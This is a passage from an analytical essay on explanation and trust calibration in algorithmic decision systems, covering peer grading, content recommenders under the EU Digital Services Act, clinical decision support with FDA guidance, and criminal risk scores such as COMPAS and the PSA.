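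The evidence for the middle level is weaker than it looks. With 103 people in six groups, each average comes from about 17 learners. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners at each level, but doesn't report a test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed learners. Satisfied learners who read about the procedure also scored 0.48 lower than those who saw only the grade, which accounts for about two-fifths of the narrowing of the gap. That drop may be chance, but if it is, the rise among disappointed learners, which is not much larger, could be partly chance too.

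It is also unclear whether more trust was the right result. The explanation of the procedure included an assurance that the algorithm corrected for bias, which learners couldn't check. The list of marks let them check, and the disappointed learners trusted the system less after seeing it. They may have misunderstood the figures, or some may have seen real faults. The experiment can't show which, because nobody compared the grades with an expert's. The learners also couldn't change the grade, so they weren't supervisors.

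Kizilcec suggests that a system should explain its procedure when it has violated someone's expectations. This is close to the rule of explaining to people who distrust the system, but it is easier to apply because it doesn't require a trust rating. A film service could explain its suggestions when a viewer has skipped six of them or switched off a film after ten minutes.

A trigger based on surprise misses errors that match what people expect. A learner who overrated a poor essay and received an equally generous grade would see nothing odd and get no explanation. The same would happen to a doctor whose wrong first guess matched the program's answer. Such cases can lead to overreliance. This hardly matters in a film service, but at high stakes a designer would need another trigger to catch these errors, such as low system confidence.

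### The same system in a base and on a social network

Researchers use "high stakes" loosely. Kizilcec applies it to peer grading because a course certificate depends on it, though the stakes are lower than in choosing a drug dose. Comparing high and low stakes within one study helps, and two recent studies do so, although their participants' decisions had no real consequences.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to work with an AI that flagged dangerous images. Half of the experimental groups imagined being military operators looking for security risks, and half imagined being social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. Everyone saw 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image. This mistake was either serious or minor, and came on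 the first image, the last or one in between. Afterwards, people rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust did not differ significantly overall between people who imagined a military base and those who imagined a social network.

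Freel and colleagues nevertheless conclude from comparisons between pairs of groups that people are less forgiving in the military setting. Trust among the military operators was 0.85 lower after a serious final mistake than with no mistakes, a significant difference, while trust among the moderators was 0.55 lower, which was not significant. But a significant result in only one setting does not show that the settings differ, and the analysis found no significant interaction between setting and the other factors. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The two drops in trust differ by 0.30, and two groups of moderators who saw no mistakes differed by nearly as much, 0.27. Many of the military operators' comments do mention grave consequences, so the conclusion may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence for it.

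The effect of timing matters more for trust-adaptive systems. An AI that makes one mistake in 14 images has the same record whether the mistake comes first or last, but people who had just seen a serious mistake trusted the AI least. A system that adapts to their ratings might respond by giving them reasons to believe it right after its worst error. Such reassurance could be dangerous in a military setting. Waiting for a few more decisions before reacting to a drop in trust would reduce the problem.

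Freel and colleagues did not vary explanations. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, varied both explanations and stakes, with 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 short scenarios about algorithms. Six had low stakes, such as sorting email or recommending restaurants, clothes or music, and six had high stakes, such as advising a court, controlling a car's brakes or deciding which patients to treat first. After each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm and to recommend it to others.

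People trusted the algorithms more when the stakes were low. Explanations made no detectable difference on average (p = 0.34). The study was large, but it tested only one-sentence explanations. The restaurant app's explanation was that the algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods" and had predicted accurately across many restaurants. That doesn't explain why the app picked these three restaurants, and most people don't know what clustering is. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the jargon may explain the result. The experiment shows that a technical phrase with a claim of accuracy has little effect on trust, but it doesn't show whether a useful reason would have more effect when more is at stake.

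The more informative finding concerns statistical knowledge, which the researchers tested with 14 questions. Participants who did well trusted algorithms more than others did when the stakes were low and less when the stakes were high. In the researchers' model, the difference in trust between someone with no correct answers and someone with all 14 is about +0.6 for low-stakes scenarios with an explanation and −0.6 for high-stakes ones. A plausible reason is that people who understand averages know an algorithm can be right most of the time and still fail badly in a particular case, which they can accept when choosing a restaurant but not in a court decision.

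The explanation's effect on trust also depended on people's statistical knowledge. In the model, the explanation raised trust by about a quarter of a point in low-stakes scenarios for someone who answered all 14 questions correctly, and made almost no difference in high-stakes ones. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that knowledgeable people will accept a vague assurance when the stakes are low, as in choosing dinner, but want a better explanation before they let an algorithm decide whom to hire.

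But the scenarios differ in much more than their stakes. A restaurant app and a court's risk assessment also differ in how familiar they are, whom they affect and whether most people think a machine should do the job. To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers would have to keep the system the same and change only the consequences of an error, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their one-cent and 50-cent mazes. These ratings also all measure trust, while the maze experiment measured reliance.

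### What European law requires, and the trouble with feeds

Some companies must explain their recommenders whether or not users want explanations. Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. The law firm Freshfields says platforms must explain why the system suggests certain content and how much each parameter counts, and it lists watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as example parameters. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the Act as the first supranational regulation to address how transparent and controllable recommenders are.

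The article covers platforms that distribute content for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. It probably does not cover a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed. A platform can comply by giving all users the same general explanation in a document that few people open. It does not have to give a reason beside each suggestion.

By the earlier calculation, a general account can be worthwhile, because a user reads it once and what they learn applies to every later suggestion. Suppose reading it takes three minutes, which costs $1 at $20 an hour, and leads the user to change a setting that makes each item in their feed a hundredth of a cent better. At 200 items a day, the user recovers the $1 in 50 days. This works only if the user finds the account, understands it and has a setting to change, so it would help to put the account next to the settings.

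A feed also raises an objection to the idea of low stakes. One bad video does almost no harm, but a person may watch tens of thousands in a year, and together they can affect sleep, mood or political views. Suppose each video does half a cent of harm on average, and reading even a two-second explanation costs a cent. For any single video, the explanation would cost more than the harm it could prevent, however good it was. Yet at 200 videos a day, the harm comes to $365 a year, and a calculation that considers each video separately misses this total.

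The objection is sound, but it doesn't follow that each video needs a longer explanation. If a teenager watches 40 videos about dieting, there may be nothing wrong with any one of them, and "because you watched" is an accurate reason for the 41st. Information about the total could help, such as a weekly note that a third of the feed was about dieting, with a button to see less of it. If the note takes 30 seconds to read, it costs less than $9 a year and is worthwhile if it prevents 2.4% of the harm. These figures are invented too, and nobody knows the real harm per video, but the conclusion depends only on the harm adding up while the cost of a summary stays small.

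The Digital Services Act partly reflects this, because its duties grow with a platform's size. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, including minors. They must also undergo yearly audits and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling. Reach is a reasonable stand-in for total stakes, since a small average harm adds up to a large total across 45 million people. Other EU rules require much more of systems that the law classes as high-risk for the people they judge.

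Children are the hardest case, and the experiments here are of little help with it. Freel and colleagues tested adults, and participants in the 20-country study averaged 26 years old. Freel and colleagues even used the protection of children from harmful pictures as their low-stakes setting. Evidence on feeds is limited in general, partly because platforms' terms and conditions have long restricted independent research, as *Regulating high-reach AI* points out.

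A ten-year-old would supervise a feed poorly in any case. Adults find it hard to weigh an evening's entertainment against a year's lost sleep, and a child may not see any loss. A parent can make that judgment but doesn't see the videos, so a summary would help the parent more than a line of text under each clip would help the child. For families where nobody reads the summary, the platform would have to change the feed itself, for example by turning profiling off for children unless a parent turns it on.

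## Clinical decision support: what a doctor needs in order to check the advice

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals make decisions, from drug interaction alerts to suggested diagnoses. The professional often has to judge its advice with incomplete evidence about the patient.

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman arrives in hospital short of breath. Her temperature is 37.8 °C, her ankles are swollen, and the radiologist reports shadows at the base of both lungs. A program reads her record and suggests pneumonia, with 80% confidence. If she has heart failure instead, antibiotics won't help her, and the fluids that doctors often give with them could make her worse.

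A one-line reason, like those a film service gives for its recommendations, might be "Because she is breathless and has shadows on her lungs". Both facts are true, but they fit heart failure just as well, so the doctor needs more than this to check the diagnosis.

| Information | What the program might show | What the doctor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data used | Age, temperature, yesterday's blood count, X-ray report | The program never received this morning's BNP, a blood test that is usually high in heart failure |
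| Evidence behind the advice | A statistical model of 40,000 winter admissions | Pneumonia is less common now, in June |
| Confidence for this patient | 80% | One in five such patients has something else |
| Population tested | Three city hospitals, with 10% of patients over 80 | The developer tested it on few people like her |
| Known failures | Often mistakes heart failure for pneumonia in patients over 80 | Which other diagnosis to rule out |

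The confidence figure can mislead a doctor who doesn't know where the program fails. Suppose the program has shown 80% for 1,000 patients, and 800 of them had pneumonia. The developer can honestly report that the figure is well calibrated overall. But if 100 of these patients were over 80 years old, and only 45 of those had pneumonia, the chance of pneumonia for a patient in that age group is closer to 45%.

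If reading all this took 90 seconds a patient, a doctor with 20 patients would spend half an hour a day on it. The evidence, the tested population and the known failures are the same for every patient, so the doctor could read them once, but might then forget them, as drivers forgot the limits of their cruise control. It would be better if the program compared each patient with the tested population and displayed a warning only for someone like this woman. Whether the warning appeared would then depend on the case, not on how much the doctor trusts the program.

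### Skipped and misused explanations

An early study suggested that doctors can get too much explanation as well as too little. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, watched health professionals use a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. A fuller explanation of the facts behind a diagnosis raised their trust in the system but also led them to rely on it too much. A less detailed one made them doubt the system and rely too much on their own judgement. The system's confidence made only a slight difference. The study was small and exploratory, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size. Participants also wanted help comparing the suggested diagnosis with alternatives, which a list of supporting facts doesn't provide.

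A fuller explanation also doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, asked 16 doctors and pharmacists from British cancer departments to think aloud while they checked ten prescriptions each. A mock-up AI tool recommended confirming or rejecting each prescription and explained why, but some of its recommendations were wrong.

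Many participants skipped explanations. Some found them too long or felt that they slowed the work, and others thought they repeated known facts or had little to do with clinical practice. One pharmacist said, "I was not really interested in reading the explanation". Others read the explanations but misunderstood them, picked out whatever confirmed their first idea, or overestimated how well they understood the AI. Some gradually stopped paying attention because the explanations looked alike.

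Naiseh and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred, so their study doesn't show whether skipping is more common than misreading. But people lost interest within ten prescriptions even while a researcher watched them. A pharmacist who checks a hundred a day alone is unlikely to be more attentive.

The researchers then asked eight other doctors to design something better. The doctors sketched short summaries with the detail one click away, and ways to group related facts, such as everything about smoking. Two wanted the general account of how the AI works to list only factors with at least 15% influence. That would save time but could hide vital information. A penicillin allergy might have only 2% influence on a model's decisions overall, because few patients have one, but it could be the only fact that matters for a patient who does. A cut-off based on possible harm would be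 safer. The study didn't test whether any of these designs led to better decisions.

### A biased model that revealed its bias

The best-known experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model tested a fault involving old age, as in the invented patient's case. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published it in *JAMA* in 2023, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

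The clinicians assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI's ratings. A reasonably accurate model rated three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased rated the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's rating. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows their accuracy with it.

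| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmap did not significantly reduce the 11.3-point loss from the biased models. Its estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The clinicians were accepting diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have, the mistake that would harm the 82-year-old woman.

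Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice such obvious faults. But a clinician reading a heatmap must know what the colours mean, see that the coloured bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that they should ignore the rating. A plain sentence such as "This rating depends mostly on the patient's age" might work better, but the experiment didn't include one. It might not, though, because the charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study named each factor and still failed to expose wrong scores.

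The clinicians were younger than average and completed an online survey, with no patient to examine. At a bedside, they might have noticed more or been too rushed to look at the heatmap.

Later research with clinicians hasn't settled the matter, partly because few studies give them wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow it more often would look like an improvement.

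*Can Less Be More?*, a 2025 study by De Vries, Franke and Schrills, included wrong advice in 3 of 12 real cases of broken forearms in children. Eleven physicians and ten medical students used two programs. One recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and gave arguments for them, while the other commented on ideas that the user proposed. The effect of the choice of program did not differ significantly between physicians and students. The students seemed to cope worse with wrong advice when they had to propose the ideas themselves, but 21 people are far too few to be sure. The worry is still reasonable, because users have to know which diagnoses are plausible before they can ask a program about them.

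### Telling people what a model gets wrong

Another approach is to warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this on 418 members of the British public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). None of them had to make a clinical decision, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

Each person saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. An assessment consisted of a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable the model was on that image, and a map of the areas that affected its answer. For each lesion, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the assessment and estimated how accurate it was. The researchers varied what people learned beforehand:

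- One group received little information and no examples.
- Three groups saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or one of each.
- A fifth group saw one of each and also learned about a limitation. Slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same.

The researchers then compared people's ratings with several measures of how well the AI had performed. They conclude that only the statement of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual lesions. A general trust questionnaire showed no such effect once they allowed for differences between people, such as their tendency to trust AI.

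This is weaker support for stating limits than it appears. The significant difference in trust was between the group that learned about the limitation and the group that learned least, but the first group had also seen examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same pair of examples without the limitation, and the researchers found no significant difference between those two groups. The difference they did find appeared on only three of the six measures of the AI's performance.

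The limitation was also hard to use. Someone who learns that blur can change the answer still doesn't know whether it has changed this one, so they can only become warier of every assessment, including the right ones. A warning that the system "often mistakes heart failure for pneumonia in patients over 80" is much more useful, because the doctor can see who is over 80 and knows what to test for. These studies don't show that doctors would act on such a warning.

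Practice didn't improve people's calibration over the 15 lesions either. The set of lesions they saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for what they had learned beforehand. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But part of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. If two people both report trust of 70, and the AI was right 70% of the time for one and 50% for the other, their calibration differs by 20 points even if neither noticed how well the AI was doing.

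### Explanation or proof of accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether a doctor needs reasons for each recommendation. Those who favour explanations argue that a mistake can kill, that the doctor is responsible for it, and that nobody can responsibly act on advice they can't examine. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) give the more practical argument that an explanation lets a radiologist compare the model's reasoning with their own knowledge and so spot the model's biases case by case.

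They add that explanations aren't enough. The model should also flag any patient unlike those it was trained on, because its explanation for that patient may be meaningless. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere will inevitably have such patients. For the 82-year-old woman, the flag would be the automatic warning about her age.

The other side holds that doctors need proof that a program works but don't need to know how. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already operates this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and convincing theories have led them to use treatments that proved useless or harmful. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to the explanations themselves.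 A heatmap shows where a model found something important, but not what it found there. A coloured patch of lung might mean that the model detected an infection or reacted to something irrelevant in the same place. They recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead.

Some results support them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of what had influenced the prediction. The further gain from the map wasn't significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, about one in six, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

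Explanations are supposed to help in the few cases where the model fails, so their supporters can fairly object that the neurosurgeons' average accuracy is the wrong test. Jabbour's experiment did test such cases, though, and found no clear benefit.

Their better reply is that validation also gives only an average. A program can be right 90% of the time across a hospital and still be usually wrong about women in their eighties, which matters to a doctor treating one of them. AI devices are also validated much less often than the argument from aspirin requires. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US regulator had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time, and only three had evidence on outcomes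 such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still be accurate, since a developer can test accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial. But modern drugs have to pass much harder tests, so the comparison with drugs supports running more trials of AI devices.

Those who put accuracy first would rightly answer that a lack of trials is a reason to run them, and that an explanation that doesn't catch errors is a poor substitute. On present evidence, a hospital that can't afford both explanations and testing should spend its money on testing the program on its own patients.

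Still, the two sides disagree about less than they seem to. Of the five kinds of information in the table, the tested population and the known failures are results of validation, and the confidence figure needs validation before anyone should believe it. Both sides should want the doctor to have all three. They disagree about whether the doctor needs reasons for the individual diagnosis. Even there, the system should probably list the data it used, because a doctor can see in seconds that a blood test is missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped people solve mazes when the explanations made an answer much easier to check. A list of the data can do that, while a coloured patch on an X-ray usually doesn't.

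A counter-explanation for the invented patient, like those Srinivasan and Thomason showed to highly trusting doctors, would mention her swollen ankles. But none of the medical studies described here adjusted the information to the clinician's trust, so it is unknown whether doing so would help with a real program on a ward.

### The American test: can a professional review the basis?

US law gives developers a reason to explain their software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software isn't a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review whether it is safe and effective. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, corrects one from 6 January. It is guidance, so developers may meet the law in other ways.

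Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that professionals discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

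For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the data it needs, and describe in plain language how it works. They should also describe the patients in the underlying data and the results of validation studies, including groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The output should flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. These recommendations cover most of the table for the 82-year-old woman, except the confidence figure, which the agency doesn't specifically ask for. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overload.

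In two of the agency's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what it shows the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it isn't a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also fails the test, however well it explains its output, because a doctor has no time to review the basis. The FDA adds that automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, gets worse when they must act fast. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the January revision moved the restriction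 on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so it isn't clear whether the term covers the case of the 82-year-old woman, whom a doctor should treat within hours.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

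The fourth criterion depends on whether anyone could catch a mistake, and only indirectly on how much harm the mistake would do. A wrong cancer drug can do as much harm as a missed case of sepsis, but a doctor choosing a cancer drug has time to read about it. This is a sensible approach, since the potential harm matters little if doctors reliably prevent it. However, the law lets the health secretary bring software back under regulation if it is likely to have serious consequences for health.

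The weakness is that doctors may not review the basis for the advice even when they can. The FDA says developers may in some cases need to test whether people can use the information, but the pharmacists who skipped explanations could have read them. Software that meets the standard also avoids the agency's own review, so an unread explanation may be the main protection a patient has.

Jabbour's experiment undermines this approach less than the University of Michigan suggests in saying that regulators "pinned their hopes" on clinicians spotting flaws in explanations. Software that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion, so the agency regulates it as a device with or without a heatmap. Regulators most need an experiment on written reasons, because programs that give these can go unregulated. If clinicians were equally bad at spotting errors in written reasons, that would undermine the approach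 more.

For generative AI, the FDA is considering a scheme that directly accounts for stakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from a business lobby, describes a discussion paper that proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much an error would matter. The Chamber supports the idea but wants refinements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments from patients, health providers and companies.

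*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. They are surely right about a program's general accuracy, since a developer, unlike a doctor, can test it on thousands of patients. But only someone at the hospital can notice that the 82-year-old woman's blood test came back after the program made its suggestion.

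## Risk scores in criminal courts: information owed to the judge and the defendant

A criminal risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges may see a pretrial score when deciding whether to release a person awaiting trial, and a sentencing score when choosing a punishment. The judge is the supervisor, since the judge can follow the score or ignore it. But the defendant suffers the consequences of a mistake, and may have to argue against a prosecutor, while a patient rarely has to argue against a doctor.

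### What 7 out of 10 means

Wisconsin's prison and probation service uses COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016) describes the chart that a sentencing judge receives from the program. It has three bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10, for the risk of pretrial offending, of any new offence and of a violent offence.

A risk score of 7 ranks the defendant above roughly 60% of a comparison group. It does not mean a 70% chance of a new offence. Suppose that, within two years, police rearrest 400 of every 1,000 people who score 7. The score doesn't show whether this defendant will be among those 400 or the other 600. An arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest.

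The score can also surprise people who take its label literally. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without a violent offence. No score shows what punishment someone deserves, which is a large part of what a sentencing judge has to decide.

### Loomis and the five cautions

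Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report on his background with a COMPAS chart attached, and all three bars on the chart showed high risk. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

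Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The justices upheld his sentence without dissent.

| Loomis's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so he couldn't check the score | He saw the same report as the judge and could correct its 21 questions and answers about his record |
| The score describes a group, but he had a right to an individual sentence | A judge may weigh the score with other factors if it doesn't decide the matter |
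| The formula takes sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so this makes the score more accurate, and he hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex |

The first answer is the weakest. The report listed 12 earlier arrests. If two of them had belonged to another man with the same name, Loomis could have corrected the number. But he couldn't have shown whether ten arrests would have lowered his score from high to medium, so a judge might reasonably have given the correction little weight.

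The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, regardless of how much the judge trusts the program.

| Caution | What a judge can do with it in a particular case |
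|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights secret | Doubt every score equally |
| The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | Doubt every score equally |
| Some studies ask whether it overrates the risk of minority defendants | Discount some scores, by an unknown amount |
| Nobody has validated it on people in Wisconsin, and it needs regular updating | Doubt every score equally |
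| Its designers meant it for treatment, supervision and parole | Use it to choose a treatment programme, not a prison term |

Only the last caution points to a particular action. The third, which refers to "questions", could have been more useful to a judge if it had included figures from an analysis the court cites, along with the company's reply. The analysis, by the news organisation ProPublica, looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new offence within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputes the analysis.

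Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a judge who considers a score and one who relies on it can write the same reasons. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. This is a better idea, since it makes the judge address the cautions. Abrahamson also admitted that the justices hadn't understood COMPAS. They had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

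### Whether the warnings change decisions

In Loomis's case, the report given to the sentencing judge already warned that risk scores were not for deciding whether to imprison an offender, but the judge cited the score anyway when ruling out probation. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. That may be true, but people are bad at identifying what influenced their decisions.

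Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed people's estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Plainer wording made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

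In one version, which added strong graphic warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, participants did follow the advice less. Unfortunately, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. In court, as in the opening example of the wary supervisor, a general warning seems to lower reliance without helping anyone pick out the bad advice. The participants weren't judges, and trained judges may do better, but I doubt a page of cautions would do much for a judge who has already read it many times.

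### What a judge in Wisconsin did with a score

The best evidence about real judges comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin (Imai et al., 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The PSA gives each arrestee separate scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires money.

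For 30 months, an arrestee's case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from a defence lawyer about the person's job, family and time in the area.

The percentages below come from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
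|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The PSA moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, in line with its recommendations, but the two shifts cancelled out in the total. The analysis found no improvement in how well cash bail matched the arrestees who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. The PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge and were also harsher. When the judge didn't see the PSA and the two disagreed, the PSA recommended cash bail about two-thirds of the time.

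The judge relied on the PSA somewhat more, and apparently followed it into about as many mistakes as it prevented.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how the measured effect changes. For instance, a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn how it scores defendants and apply that knowledge to the other half, which would make the PSA look less influential than it is.

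*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second trial, in four Utah counties, to develop a new kind of risk score. Utah judges make the first decision about release without a hearing. They work from an online file that contains the charges, the police account, any criminal history they look up and, in half of the experiment, the PSA. The researchers could see everything the judge saw, which is rare and makes it much easier to work out why a judge released one person and not another. But without a hearing, no defence lawyer is there to point out an error.

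In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score. Pruss argues that distrust doesn't explain this, and that county customs, changes that had weakened the score and the way it reached judges mattered more. If so, a trust-adaptive program would wrongly treat a judge who never followed the score as distrustful and offer reassurance, when the judge may have found nothing useful in the score.

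### Advice only when it should help

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour with and without a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

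In a 2021 study, Green and Chen had 2,140 people make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made participants react more strongly to increases in risk when deciding whom to detain, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A judge has to weigh public safety against the liberty of someone who hasn't been convicted. A risk score informs only the judgment about public safety, so it can improve the prediction and still make the decision worse.

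Chen also worked on a system that sometimes withholds its score. In Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), a person first read about a defendant and estimated the chance of a violation, and a second model then decided whether to show the algorithm's estimate. The researchers trained that model on 6,250 predictions by 250 people about 500 defendants. They labeled showing the estimate as the right choice if the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, and withholding it as the right choice otherwise.

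Suppose a defendant violated the terms of release, which counts as 100%. A person who predicted 30% was off by 70 points, and an algorithm that predicted 60% was off by 40, so the model learns to give advice in cases like this. In a large experiment, people advised this way predicted better than people who got advice every time.

Basing silence on who is likely to be wrong is more sensible than basing it on trust, but it would be hard to do in a courtroom. The data covered only defendants who had been released, since nobody can know what a detained person would have done, so the model was not trained on the people whom judges considered too dangerous to release. A judge who knew how the system worked would also read its silence as approval of their first estimate, and the defendant could hardly contest that approval because no message had appeared.

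### Why the judge's confidence doesn't settle it

A defendant whom the state is about to lock up partly because of a risk score needs to know enough about the score to argue that it is wrong. This differs from a hospital or a car, where the case for showing information depends on what the supervisor will do with it.

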